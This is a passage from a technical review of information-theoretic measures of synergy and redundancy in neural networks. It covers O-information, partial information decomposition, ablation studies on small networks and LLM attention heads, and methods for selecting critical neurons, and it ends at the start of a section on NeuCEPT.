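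The next step is to estimate the entropies. Clauw and colleagues used a Gaussian copula, a method that Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, developed for brain recordings. Dividing each neuron's values into ten bins and counting how often each combination occurs would work poorly with only 10,000 images, because six neurons and a label with ten classes would have ten million possible combinations.

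The method first ranks the images by a neuron's value. It then replaces each rank with the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so the median image gets 0 and an image that ranks above 97.7% of the others gets 2. After doing this for every variable separately, it assumes that all the variables together follow a joint normal distribution. The entropies then depend only on the correlation matrix R:

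H = ½ log₂ [ (2πe)ⁿ · det R ]

The determinant, det R, is 1 when no variables are correlated and approaches 0 as one variable becomes a linear function of the others. In the O-information, the constants cancel:

Ω = ½ [ (n − 2) · log₂ det R − Σ_j log₂ det R₋ⱼ ]

where R₋ⱼ is the correlation matrix without variable j. Six neurons and the label have only 21 correlations, which 10,000 images are enough to estimate well.

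A layer of 20 neurons contains 38,760 groups of six, and the researchers scored each one together with the label. To find larger groups, they started from the best group of six and added one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that improved the score most. Growing a group from six to all 20 neurons takes 105 calculations, while scoring every group of seven or more would take 988,116. They ran the search once for the lowest score, which they call the layer's synergy, and once for the highest, its redundancy.

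Adding neurons one at a time can miss groups. If seven neurons determine the label only when all seven are known, no six of them look more informative about the label than other neurons, so nothing guides the search toward the group.

### Redundancy in early layers and synergy in late ones

Redundancy dominated in the early layers of these networks and synergy in the last. Clauw and colleagues suggest that neurons in the first layer detect features that many digits share, such as edges, while neurons in the last layer respond to features of particular classes. They didn't examine what the neurons respond to, so this is a conjecture. They present the scores only in bar charts, without numerical values.

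They note that their result seems to contradict Amjad and colleagues, who had found redundancy in the last layers using the mutual information of single neurons. A later study also found more redundancy in deeper layers. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measure what they call the average degree of redundancy:

r = Σ_j I(x_j; y) / I(X; y)

where y is the label, x_j is one neuron and X is the whole layer. It is the number of individual neurons from which one could read a typical piece of information about the label. If three neurons each copy the label, r is 3, and if the label is the XOR of the three, r is 0.

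Gutknecht and colleagues trained digit classifiers with five hidden layers, three of which had five neurons each. Each neuron had only eight possible output levels, so the researchers could calculate entropies from counts without assuming a normal distribution. In all ten runs, the first of these three five-neuron layers had a lower degree of redundancy by the end of training than either of the two deeper ones.

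The two studies found opposite trends, but they don't directly contradict each other. Gutknecht and colleagues averaged over whole layers of five neurons, while Clauw and colleagues looked for the most extreme groups in layers of 20. The difference in their measures could also explain the opposite trends, because r includes only information about the label, while O-information includes every relationship among the variables.

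### Synergy unrelated to the label

Suppose three neurons form an XOR among themselves, so that x₃ = x₁ XOR x₂, and the label is an independent coin flip. The neurons then reveal nothing about the label. All four variables together have 3 bits of entropy, and each alone has 1. Leaving out one of the neurons leaves 3 bits, and leaving out the label leaves 2. The O-information is

Ω = 2 · 3 + 4 · 1 − (3 + 3 + 3 + 2) = −1

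A search for synergy would therefore select these neurons, even though they are useless for the classification. One can correct the score by subtracting the O-information of the neurons on their own:

Δ = Ω(X, y) − Ω(X) = −1 − (−1) = 0

*Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information* (Stramaglia, Scagliarini and colleagues, 2020) introduced this correction. Stramaglia and Marinazzo worked on both that paper and the MNIST study, but the MNIST study uses the uncorrected score. The correction would make no difference for two neurons, because the O-information of two variables is always zero, but the MNIST search starts with six.

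Stramaglia and colleagues also write the correction in terms of mutual information. For k neurons,

Δ = (1 − k) · I(y; X) + Σ_j I(y; X without x_j)

Every term contains the label, so Δ is zero whenever the neurons and the label are independent. For an XOR pair that determines the label, Δ is (1 − 2) · 1 + 0 + 0 = −1, as it should be.

Stramaglia and colleagues applied a version of Δ for time series to 169 recording channels in the brain of a macaque that was judging the direction of moving dots. An earlier study had sorted the neurons by whether their activity carried information about the animal's decision. Stramaglia and colleagues looked for groups that helped to predict the activity of the informative neurons one step later. As the synergistic groups grew, neurons from the uninformative class played a larger part in them than the others did, although a single-neuron score would discard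 these neurons. However, the groups were chosen to predict the activity of other neurons, not the animal's decision.

### What the corrected score measures

Rearranging the formula for Δ gives

Δ = I(y; X) − Σ_j I(y; x_j | the other neurons)

Each term in the sum is the information about the label that is lost when only that neuron is missing. If two neurons each copy a one-bit label, losing either one loses no information, so Δ is 1 − 0 = +1. For an XOR pair, losing either neuron loses the whole bit, so Δ is 1 − 2 = −1. Like the joint effect on damage in ablation, the corrected score is a comparison of single losses with a total. Gutknecht and colleagues define the same quantity and call it the "dual redundancy-synergy index".

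They also checked whether these losses of information predict what happens when a trained network loses a neuron. They set each neuron in the three equal layers to zero, one at a time, and measured the drop in test accuracy. The rank correlation between this drop and the neuron's share of lost information was 0.72 across all three layers and ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 within single layers. Weight size, activation statistics and a gradient-based score mostly did not predict the drop.

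A second set of networks was trained with one random neuron of a chosen layer silenced at every step. The information that depended on single neurons in that layer fell by a factor of about 100. Removing a neuron from such a layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in ordinary networks. These experiments connect the information measure to the effects of removing neurons, which the MNIST study does not do.

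Accuracy can fall even when the remaining neurons still hold all the information about the label, because the fixed weights of the next layers may not be able to extract it. Gutknecht and colleagues therefore use the lost information to derive only a lower limit on the damage.

The redundancy in early layers may also come from correlations between neurons that have nothing to do with the label. None of the losses in the rearranged formula can be negative, so Δ can't be larger than I(y; X). A label with ten classes has an entropy of at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so including the label can add at most 3.3 bits of redundancy to a group. Any redundancy above that comes from the neurons' relationships with one another. First-layer pre-activations are weighted sums of the same pixels, and neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so these neurons are likely to be correlated whether or not they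 help identify the digits. Subtracting Ω(X) from the published scores would show how much of the pattern across layers is related to the label.

Another index that takes the label into account subtracts the group's joint information from the sum of its members' separate information:

RSI = Σ_j I(x_j; y) − I(X; y)

*Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar, 2024) shows that this redundancy-synergy index equals O-information for two neurons and a label, but generally differs from it for larger groups. The three scores can then give very different results, as in the following three-neuron examples.

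| Relationship between three neurons and the label | O-information | RSI | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons form an XOR, label is independent | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every neuron copies a one-bit label | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Label is the XOR of all three neurons | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Any two neurons determine the label, one alone reveals nothing | 0 | −1.58 | +1.58 |

In the last row, the label y and the neurons can each be 0, 1 or 2. Neuron 1 has a random value x₁, neuron 2 is x₁ + y and neuron 3 is x₁ + 2y, with both sums taken modulo 3. RSI is negative because no neuron is informative alone. Δ is positive because the group can lose any one of its neurons without losing information. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who calls a group "synergistic" needs to specify which index they are using. Δ is more relevant for predicting the effect of losing one neuron.

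### What a Gaussian copula can detect

The Gaussian copula can also miss the synergy that the method is supposed to find, because it reduces a group to the correlations between pairs of variables. In the XOR example, which is the standard example of synergy, every pair is independent. All the correlations are therefore zero, det R is 1, and the estimated O-information is 0, while the true value is −1.

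It does find synergy in a plain sum. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where the two neurons and the noise are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Then y has variance 3, and the information is

I(x₁; y) = I(x₂; y) = ½ log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.29 bits

I(x₁, x₂; y) = ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79 bits

The O-information is 0.29 + 0.29 − 0.79 ≈ −0.21 bits. It is negative because each neuron's value obscures the other's contribution to the sum. Once neuron 2 is known, neuron 1 carries 0.5 bits about y instead of 0.29.

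But the contributions of these neurons add, so an ablation study would find no joint effect on y beyond the sum of their separate effects. If the two neurons have a correlation of 0.8 and everything else stays the same, the O-information becomes +0.66 bits, which indicates redundancy instead of synergy, even though their contributions still add. With a Gaussian copula, a low score for a pair mainly means that both neurons correlate with the label and not much with each other. It doesn't show that the network combines them in an AND or XOR pattern.

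Ince and colleagues point out that their estimate of mutual information is a lower bound, so a wrong assumption about the joint distribution can't make it too high. But O-information adds some information terms and subtracts others, so errors in those terms can make its estimate either too high or too low.

The copula assumes that a variable's values have an order, but the order of the digits has no meaning for this task. Clauw and colleagues describe the label as a vector of class labels and don't specify how they encoded it. If they ranked the digits from 0 to 9, renumbering the classes would change which neurons look important. For example, if all digits are equally common, a neuron active exactly on the digits 5 to 9 and a neuron active exactly on the odd digits each carry 1 bit about the label. But the first has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the digit and the second only 0.17, so a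 copula would make the second look nearly uninformative.

Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Bias in O-Information Estimation* that no method exists for estimating O-information from a mixture of discrete and continuous variables. The corrected score avoids this problem because Δ needs only the mutual information between the label and groups of neurons. Ince and colleagues provide two estimators of this mutual information. Both fit a separate normal distribution to the neurons' values for each class, then subtract the average entropy within classes from the entropy over all images. One computes the overall entropy from the combined class distributions, and the other from a single normal distribution fitted to all images. Neither requires the classes to be ordered, and Clauw and colleagues used both for their single-neuron baselines.

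Fitting each class separately can also detect some XOR patterns. Suppose two independent, normally distributed neurons determine the label by whether their signs agree. All the pairwise correlations are zero, so the copula's O-information is 0. Within the class where the signs agree, however, the neurons have a correlation of about 0.64, and in the other class it is −0.64. If one uses a single normal distribution for the overall entropy, the estimated information is

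I(x₁, x₂; y) ≈ −½ log₂ (1 − 0.64²) ≈ 0.37 bits

Each neuron alone still shares 0 bits with the label, so Δ is about −0.37. The true value is −1, so the estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude.

### What retraining shows

Clauw and colleagues also tested whether the most synergistic neurons are important. They relied on the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a smaller one that could match its accuracy if trained by itself. They decided against ablation because it gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, which could lower accuracy by themselves.

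They selected the most synergistic group in each layer, reset its weights to their values from before training, froze the other neurons and trained the network again. For comparison, they removed neurons at random and ranked single neurons by their mutual information with the label, using each of the two estimators. The network lost the least accuracy with the synergistic groups, while both mutual-information rankings did about as well as random choice. Like the scores for the layers, these results appear only in a chart.

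If the synergistic groups are better, that result is useful for making networks smaller, but it is weak evidence of what the original networks used. Resetting the weights erases what the neurons had learned to compute, and retraining can give them new functions. Only the choice of neurons and their random starting weights remain from the original network. It is also unclear whether the frozen neurons were set to zero or continued to pass on signals, which the retrained neurons could have used.

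The copula suggests that the selected groups may do well because their neurons differ from one another. Such neurons may be a better starting point for retraining than near-duplicates, which a ranking by single scores can easily select. To test this, one could retrain groups of neurons chosen only for their low correlations with one another, without using the label, and also retrain the most redundant groups for comparison. To learn whether the original network depended on the synergistic neurons, one would have to ablate them in that network and compare the damage with that from ablating other groups of the same size.

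### Small samples and newer estimators

Researchers can instead count combinations of binned values, but this can mislead if there are too few samples. Gehlen and colleagues simulated groups of three variables and found that independent variables can then look strongly synergistic. A small sample makes the entropy seem lower than it is, which may have happened with Bouchaffra's attention heads. The effect is largest for the joint entropy of all three variables, which has a positive sign in the formula, so the O-information comes out too low.

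For three independent variables with K equally filled bins each and N samples, their approximation of the error simplifies to

error ≈ −(K − 1)³ / (2N · ln 2)

With ten bins and 10,000 samples, the error is only about −0.05 bits. With 1,000 samples, it is about −0.53 bits, although the approximation is rough when the number of samples is no larger than the number of possible combinations. Gehlen and colleagues found that the formula only partly corrects the error. They recommend simulating independent variables with the same number of bins and samples to see what score appears without any relationship.

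A search adds to the problem because it picks the lowest of thousands of scores, which can be extreme by chance. To check for this in their brain recordings, Stramaglia and colleagues compared the score after each added neuron with scores from time-shifted copies of that neuron's recording. The shift breaks the neuron's link with the others. In their example, the largest synergistic group to pass this test had five neurons. Clauw and colleagues report no such comparison for MNIST, but chance is probably a smaller concern there than the Gaussian assumption, because there are 10,000 images and so few correlations to estimate.

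*SΩI* (2024) introduces an estimator for continuous variables that doesn't require binning the data or assuming a normal distribution. It rewrites O-information as a combination of distances between probability distributions, and estimates those distances from the score function, which describes how the logarithm of the probability density changes from point to point. The estimator could in principle detect XOR patterns among pre-activations that a Gaussian copula misses. It would still need the correction for synergy unrelated to the label, because that problem comes from how O-information is defined, not how it is estimated.

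### Larger layers

Clauw and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were small and that the search would have to scale to larger ones. Convolutional networks pose another problem because each neuron produces a whole map of values. Averaging the map into one number would make the calculation possible but discard most of its content.

A follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024), studied a hidden layer of 250 neurons in a network that learned to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. Such networks can show grokking, which means that they first memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to solve new ones. The researchers grouped neurons with similar activations into ten clusters and calculated the O-information for all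 1,013 combinations of two or more clusters.

Synergy rose before the network began to solve new problems. With a weak penalty on large weights, synergy rose, fell and rose again before that point, while with a stronger penalty it rose only once. The researchers suggest that an early peak could predict grokking, but they say confirming this would require more models and statistical tests. They left the answer to the sum out of the calculation, so the scores measure only how the clusters relate to one another. Clustering also hides part of the redundancy, because similar neurons end up in the same cluster.

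To test whether the synergistic neurons mattered, the researchers trained them alone, with all other neurons set to zero. With the stronger penalty, this smaller network began to solve new problems after fewer passes through the data than the full network did. The researchers also trained the neurons that the search had not selected. In the networks where synergy rose directly before grokking, they describe the difference between the two groups as "not that large". The unselected neurons could evidently learn much of the task too, so the result is weak evidence that synergy identifies the important neurons. The researchers call the findings preliminary and suspect that the clusters are too crude.

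Gutknecht and colleagues applied their measures to larger layers without clustering. They trained a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on photographs of faces. They treated each activation in a layer, up to 2,048 in total, as a separate variable and used the input image in place of a label. In the main version of the network, which compressed each image to 128 numbers, the information that depended on any single activation was practically zero in every layer.

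One likely reason is that the activations only had to distinguish the training images, and a small part of such a large layer can do that. A measure that is zero for every activation can't rank them. In a layer like this, one would have to measure how much information disappears when a whole group is missing, and there are again too many possible groups to test them all.

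## Can synergy be measured separately from redundancy, and do synergistic parts matter more?

O-information measures only the balance between synergy and redundancy, so a group with a lot of both can score zero. Suppose two neurons each carry two bits, using four activation levels. One bit is the same in both neurons, and the other is a private random bit, independent for each neuron. The label also has two bits, the shared bit and the XOR of the two private bits. The pair supplies one bit of the label redundantly and one synergistically, but its O-information with the label is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

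Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition in 2010 to measure the two quantities separately.

### Three equations and four unknowns

The decomposition divides the information that two neurons carry about a label into four parts. Redundant information R is available from either neuron. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from only one of them. Synergistic information S is available only from both together. The parts must add up as follows:

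I(x₁; y) = R + U₁

I(x₂; y) = R + U₂

I(x₁, x₂; y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

We can measure the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns, so the equations determine only the difference between redundancy and synergy, R − S. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023) attributes this gap to classical information theory having no concept of "sameness". Mutual information measures how many bits each neuron supplies, but not whether different neurons supply the same bits.

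A further rule has to supply the fourth equation. A common choice is minimum mutual information, which sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single values:

R = min[ I(x₁; y), I(x₂; y) ]

The synergy is then the pair's information minus that of its better neuron. The table applies this rule to five pairs, with all figures in bits. Its last column gives every value of S that the equations allow if no part can be negative.

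| Pair and label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Both | R, minimum rule | S, minimum rule | S allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label is the XOR of the neurons | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both neurons copy a one-bit label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label is the AND of the neurons | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Shared bit plus XOR, as above | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Split label: each neuron copies a different bit of a two-bit label | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

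In the AND row, each neuron is active on a random half of the images, independently of the other. The label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If neuron 1 is silent, the label is 0, and if it is active, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing whether neuron 1 is active therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty and removes 0.31.

The split-label pair shows the weakness of the minimum rule. Its two neurons are independent and each supplies a different half of the label, so it seems natural to call both bits unique. The rule instead finds one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. It gives the same result for the shared-plus-XOR pair because the measured quantities are identical. The rule always sets the weaker neuron's unique information to zero, so it counts anything new that neuron adds as synergy.

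### Why no definition has won

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 definitions and find no consensus. Williams and Beer's own definition compares the two neurons separately for each value of the label, takes the smaller amount of information each time and averages the results. It too assigns one bit of redundancy to the split-label pair. Critics objected that it compares only how much information the neurons carry, not whether they carry the same information. One later definition assigns that pair no redundancy and satisfies more of the properties in the review than any other, but it works for only two sources.

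Some of the disagreement can't be resolved by a better formula. For three or more sources, no definition that meets two basic requirements of the framework can also have all three of these properties: no part is ever negative, independent neurons that split a label have no redundancy, and renaming a variable's values changes nothing. Liardi and colleagues also prove that, even for two neurons, redundancy can't both satisfy Williams and Beer's original requirements and follow the chain rule, as mutual information does. Under that rule, the information about a two-part label equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second part once the first is known.

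Riedl and Rosas describe a definition that starts from synergy and borrows an idea from data privacy. It measures synergy as the most information one could disclose about the label without disclosing anything about either neuron alone. For the AND pair, one could disclose whether the two neurons are in the same state. If they differ, the label must be 0. Knowing whether they match gives 0.31 bits about the label, and no other permitted disclosure gives more, so the synergy is 0.31 bits, compared with 0.50 under the minimum rule.

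All 19 definitions ignore the names of a variable's values, which limits their use for predicting the effects of ablation. Swapping "active" and "silent" for both neurons and 0 and 1 for the label turns the AND pair into an OR pair, so every definition gives the two pairs the same synergy and the same redundancy. But suppose two networks compute AND and OR perfectly, again with each neuron active on a random half of the images. Setting one neuron to zero lowers accuracy to 75% in both networks. Setting both to zero leaves the AND network at 75% but lowers the OR network to 25%. The decomposition can't show that the OR network's neurons are backups for each other in the ablation sense.

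Larger groups are harder to decompose. With three neurons, the decomposition also includes mixed terms, which *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* (2018) describes as redundancies of synergies. For example, neuron 1 may copy the label while neurons 2 and 3 determine it by XOR, so the same bit is available from neuron 1 or from the other two together. The decomposition has 4 terms for two neurons, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and about 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. Most studies of networks therefore decompose pairs and average the results.

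### Synergistic neurons in small networks

In theory, synergy makes a network fragile, because losing one neuron of an XOR pair destroys all the information the pair supplied jointly. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, using networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. They trained some networks to compute the XOR of two input bits and others to copy the first bit and ignore the second. They scored each neuron by its average synergy with the other neurons in its layer, using the minimum rule and taking the joint state of the next layer, not the label, as the target. They then set neurons to zero one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic.

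Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage, especially in the XOR networks. Proca and colleagues also trained networks with dropout rates of up to 50% and found that redundancy in the hidden layers rose. This more directly supports Morcos and colleagues' suspicion that dropout leads networks to keep copies. With dropout, the copying networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed, while the XOR networks still failed quickly if the synergistic neurons were removed first.

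The results were similar under Williams and Beer's definition, but this is limited reassurance because both definitions count a split-label pair as synergistic. A neuron can score high because it carries information the others lack, even if the network doesn't combine that information with anything. Such a neuron is hard to replace, so removing it should do damage anyway. A neuron that is silent on every input has zero synergy and is harmless to remove. Ten neurons per layer are more than XOR needs, so some of the least synergistic ones may have been idle. Proca and colleagues don't compare their ranking with one based on plain mutual information or single ablations, which would show how much the synergy score adds.

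They also asked when networks develop synergy. In one experiment, recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next, learned pairs of tasks that required judging which of two signals was stronger. Synergy was higher when the two tasks used different input channels and were learned together than when both used the same channel. Networks that learned the different-channel tasks one after the other partly forgot the first and had less synergy. In another experiment, agents in a simulated arena had to use the walls around them to work out which way to go for a reward. Synergy rose when the task changed from a two-bit to a three-bit XOR, but not when only the distance to the reward increased. These scores measure synergy as a share of the total information, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more bits of synergy.

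### A synergistic core in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, January 2026) applied the approach to much larger networks. The units were attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are alternative blocks, of which the model uses only a few for each token. Each model wrote 100-token answers to six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars. At every token, the researchers recorded the length (L2 norm) of each unit's output vector, so a head's activity on one prompt became a series of 100 numbers.

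For each pair of heads, the researchers used integrated information decomposition to break down the information that the two current values carry about the next two. The method sorts this information, at both the current and the next token, into four types: redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second head, and synergistic. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. They kept only the redundancy that is still redundant at the next token and the synergy that is still synergistic.

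They averaged each head's values over all its pairs, ranked the heads once by synergy and once by redundancy, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 100 heads, where rank 100 is the highest, a head ranked 90 for synergy and 20 for redundancy scores 70. A head ranked 90 for both gets a score of 0, as does a head ranked 10 for both. The researchers measured synergy and redundancy separately, but their final score again shows only the balance between the two.

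In every model tested, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core, after a similar pattern found earlier in the human brain. They also found that the pattern was absent in Pythia-1B at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it.

It is less certain that the scores reflect heads working together. Suppose two unrelated heads each carry one bit about their own next value and none about the other's. With the joint future as the target, this case is equivalent to the split-label pair. Liardi and colleagues note that one could expect independent units in such time series to have only unique information. But applying the minimum rule throughout the 16 terms gives the pair 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with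 four other terms at −1 each. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the minimum rule, although its methods section gives Williams and Beer's definition.

Heads whose activity is steady but unrelated could therefore look highly synergistic. Pairing each head's series with another head's series from a different prompt would test this, because each series would stay as steady as before but any link between them would be broken. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such control. Their comparison with early training doesn't replace it, because training may also change how steady each head's activity is.

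### Does the core matter more?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether the models depend on the synergistic units. They ablated units in order of their synergy-redundancy rank and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. In all four models, this changed the output more than ablating units in random order, which they repeated five times.

A second experiment added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads and tested the model on problems from the MATH benchmark. For comparison, it did the same with the most redundant heads and with random ones. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant heads. The accuracies appear only in a chart.

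In these experiments, disabling the heads ranked most synergistic did more harm than disabling random heads. But the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which could explain the result by itself. In the extreme case, the top quarter of heads in a 32-layer model would be all the heads in eight middle layers. Disabling a random quarter leaves about three quarters of the heads working in every layer, and these may be able to compensate. A fairer comparison would disable random heads with the same distribution over layers, but the study doesn't include one.

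The mild effect of disturbing the redundant heads is also ambiguous. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues see it as the expected result of redundancy, which makes a system robust. But the noise affected a quarter of the heads at once. If those heads were one another's backups, disturbing all of them should have done a lot of damage, like removing both neurons of an OR pair. Either enough copies survived elsewhere in the network, or the heads share information that solving mathematics problems doesn't require.

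Finally, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, updating the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half or the redundant half. Over five runs of each kind, the differences were about 1.4 and 5.0 respectively in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within each group. These differences are large relative to that spread, but they don't convert directly to percentage points. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, for which synergy matters, while supervised training promotes memorisation. The evidence comes from one small model and one subject, and it shows which heads are most useful to train, not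 which heads the original model used.

The study has further limits as evidence about groups. The core is a list of heads with high individual averages. A head may be on the list because of its synergy with heads outside it, so the top 25% need not be a group that works together. Pairs also can't reveal a three-way XOR, because any two of its inputs give no information about the result. The study's target is the heads' own next activity rather than a decision. Two heads can predict that activity very well and have no influence on the answer, whereas Qu and colleagues measured their dividends against the probability of the correct answer. The study also records the length of a head's output but not its direction, so two heads that write opposite things can have the same recorded activity. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and name MLP layers, where the neurons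 are, as a subject for future work. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) is closer to the question of decisions, since it decomposes the information that a hidden layer carries about the class label.

### Should claims of synergy require a decomposition?

Riedl and Rosas (October 2026) argue that synergistic parts should matter more. AI researchers speak of synergy when attention heads interact, when several AI agents outperform one, and when a person and an AI system succeed where each fails alone. Nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them without a shared criterion, so Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

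They present the synergistic core as one of three examples and predict from it that the middle layers should seem dispensable on tests that don't require combining separate pieces of information, and indispensable on tests that do. Ablating the same heads on both kinds of test would check this. Rosas is also an author of the synergistic-core study and of the work by Proca and colleagues, so the three papers don't independently support one another.

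Riedl and Rosas consider an exact decomposition impractical for large systems, and they don't want it to replace simpler measures such as mutual information or O-information. They think it is mainly useful for showing what each simpler measure captures.

A more serious problem is that the proposed criterion depends on how redundancy is defined. The split-label pair has one bit of synergy by the minimum rule and none by definitions that treat its information as unique, so the same system would count as emergent under one definition and not under another. The minimum rule gives the largest redundancy that the equations allow. It therefore also gives the largest synergy, because the equations fix the difference between the two. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to justify their definition and repeat the analysis with a definition from a different family that could give a different result. They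 also recommend checking the method on known cases, including one with purely unique information.

For some pairs, the choice of definition doesn't matter. If two neurons together carry more information about the label than the sum of what each carries alone, synergy is positive under every definition that excludes negative parts. The excess is 1 bit for the XOR pair and 0.19 bits for the AND pair. Riedl and Rosas describe a similar test for larger systems, which subtracts the information in the separate parts from the information in the whole. They warn that a negative result is inconclusive, because redundancy can hide synergy.

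Even a well-supported finding of synergy describes only a statistical relationship. Riedl and Rosas accept this, and their guidelines call for interventions such as ablation before drawing conclusions about causes or mechanisms. For the AND and OR networks, that would mean removing both neurons, because neither the decomposition nor removing one neuron distinguishes the two networks.

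## How can one search for a small set of neurons that carries a decision?

Removing a group of neurons and measuring the damage takes only one run of the network, but someone must first choose the group. The last block of ResNet50 has 2,048 channels, which form about 4 × 10³⁹ different groups of 16. A computer that tested a million groups per second would need about 10²⁶ years to try them all. Researchers therefore use shortcuts. For example, one method for image classifiers selects neurons by their contribution to an answer, another by a statistical comparison with decoys, and a third by their effect on what later neurons respond to.

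### Paths that remain after pruning

One way to find the important neurons is to delete as many neurons as possible while keeping the network's answer the same. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, write this pruning objective for an image x as

minimise the difference between Φ(x) and Φ(x; m ⊙ a), with at most κ entries of m equal to 1

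where Φ is the network's output, a is the list of all activations, and m is a list of ones and zeros that marks which neurons to keep. The neurons that remain form a pathway from the input to the output.

This pathway may not have contributed to the original answer. In an invented network, for example, neurons A and B each have an activation of 1. In the next layer, neuron C copies A, and neuron D computes ReLU(B − A). The output is C + D.

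| Neurons kept | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| B and D | – | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |

Both pairs reproduce the output exactly, so they score equally on the pruning objective. But D is inactive in the intact network and becomes active only because A no longer suppresses it. Khakzar and colleagues call a neuron "dead" if its activation on the image is zero, and they consider a pathway an artefact of pruning if it contains neurons that were dead before pruning.

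To show how far this can go, they wrote a pruning algorithm that steers towards such pathways. It repeatedly removes the neuron with the smallest gradient times activation but skips neurons whose score is zero, so dead neurons stay. They applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the neurons, of which about 69% had originally been dead. The objective therefore permits such a selection, but the figure doesn't measure what ordinary pruning does. Distillation guided routing, a 2018 method, gives every neuron an adjustable gate and pushes the gates towards zero while preserving the output. When all gates started fully open, about 8% of its top neurons had originally been dead. Random starting values moved its selection much further from the neurons that had originally been active.

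### Selecting neurons by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking all neurons in the network by their contribution to the output and keeping the highest. They use two scores. NeuronMCT, where MC stands for marginal contribution, is the absolute value of gradient times activation. NeuronIntGrad uses integrated gradients:

contribution of neuron j = a_j · ∫ (∂Φ/∂a_j) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

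At each value of α, one sets the activations of the neuron's layer to α times their actual values and calculates the gradient. Khakzar and colleagues use 50 steps. The contributions of a layer's neurons add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with the whole layer set to zero. Integrated gradients is a continuous version of the Shapley value, and it too gives 0.5 to every neuron in the AND, OR and additive pairs. Conductance is a similar method, but it starts from a black image instead of a layer set to zero.

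Both scores include the neuron's activation as a factor, so a dead neuron always scores zero. The formulas therefore exclude dead neurons from the selected pathways, so their absence is no evidence that the pathways are right. For independent evidence, Khakzar and colleagues generated images that maximised the output of a network restricted to 2% of its neurons, and compared a few examples by eye. When they started from a photograph of figs, the pathways selected by contribution produced images with figs in them. Most pruned pathways produced something like noise, except those from distillation guided routing with open gates.

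They also used the pathways to find important pixels. They deleted those pixels from two sets of photographs and retrained the networks on the damaged images. Accuracy fell more than when they chose pixels by scoring them directly with the same formulas, and about as much as when they chose them with Grad-CAM, an established method. The selected neurons evidently respond to informative parts of the image. But the calculation holds all neurons outside the pathway at their original activations, so it doesn't show that the pathway could produce the answer alone.

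Whether a silent neuron gets credit depends on how the game is defined. Khakzar and colleagues prove that a silent neuron has a Shapley value of zero if the players are the recorded activations of one layer, since replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. If instead all four neurons of the invented network are players, and C and D respond to whichever of A and B remain, the Shapley values are 1/2 for C and 1/6 for each of the others. D gets as much credit as A because B and D are a working backup. Pruning can find a pathway that would be enough to produce the answer, while contributions identify one that the network was using. Preventing the answer would require disabling both pathways.

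### Selecting neurons with decoys

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, run the images of one class through the network. In each layer, they try to find the smallest set of neurons whose activations together contain all of the layer's information about that class's logit. This set is called the logit's Markov blanket.

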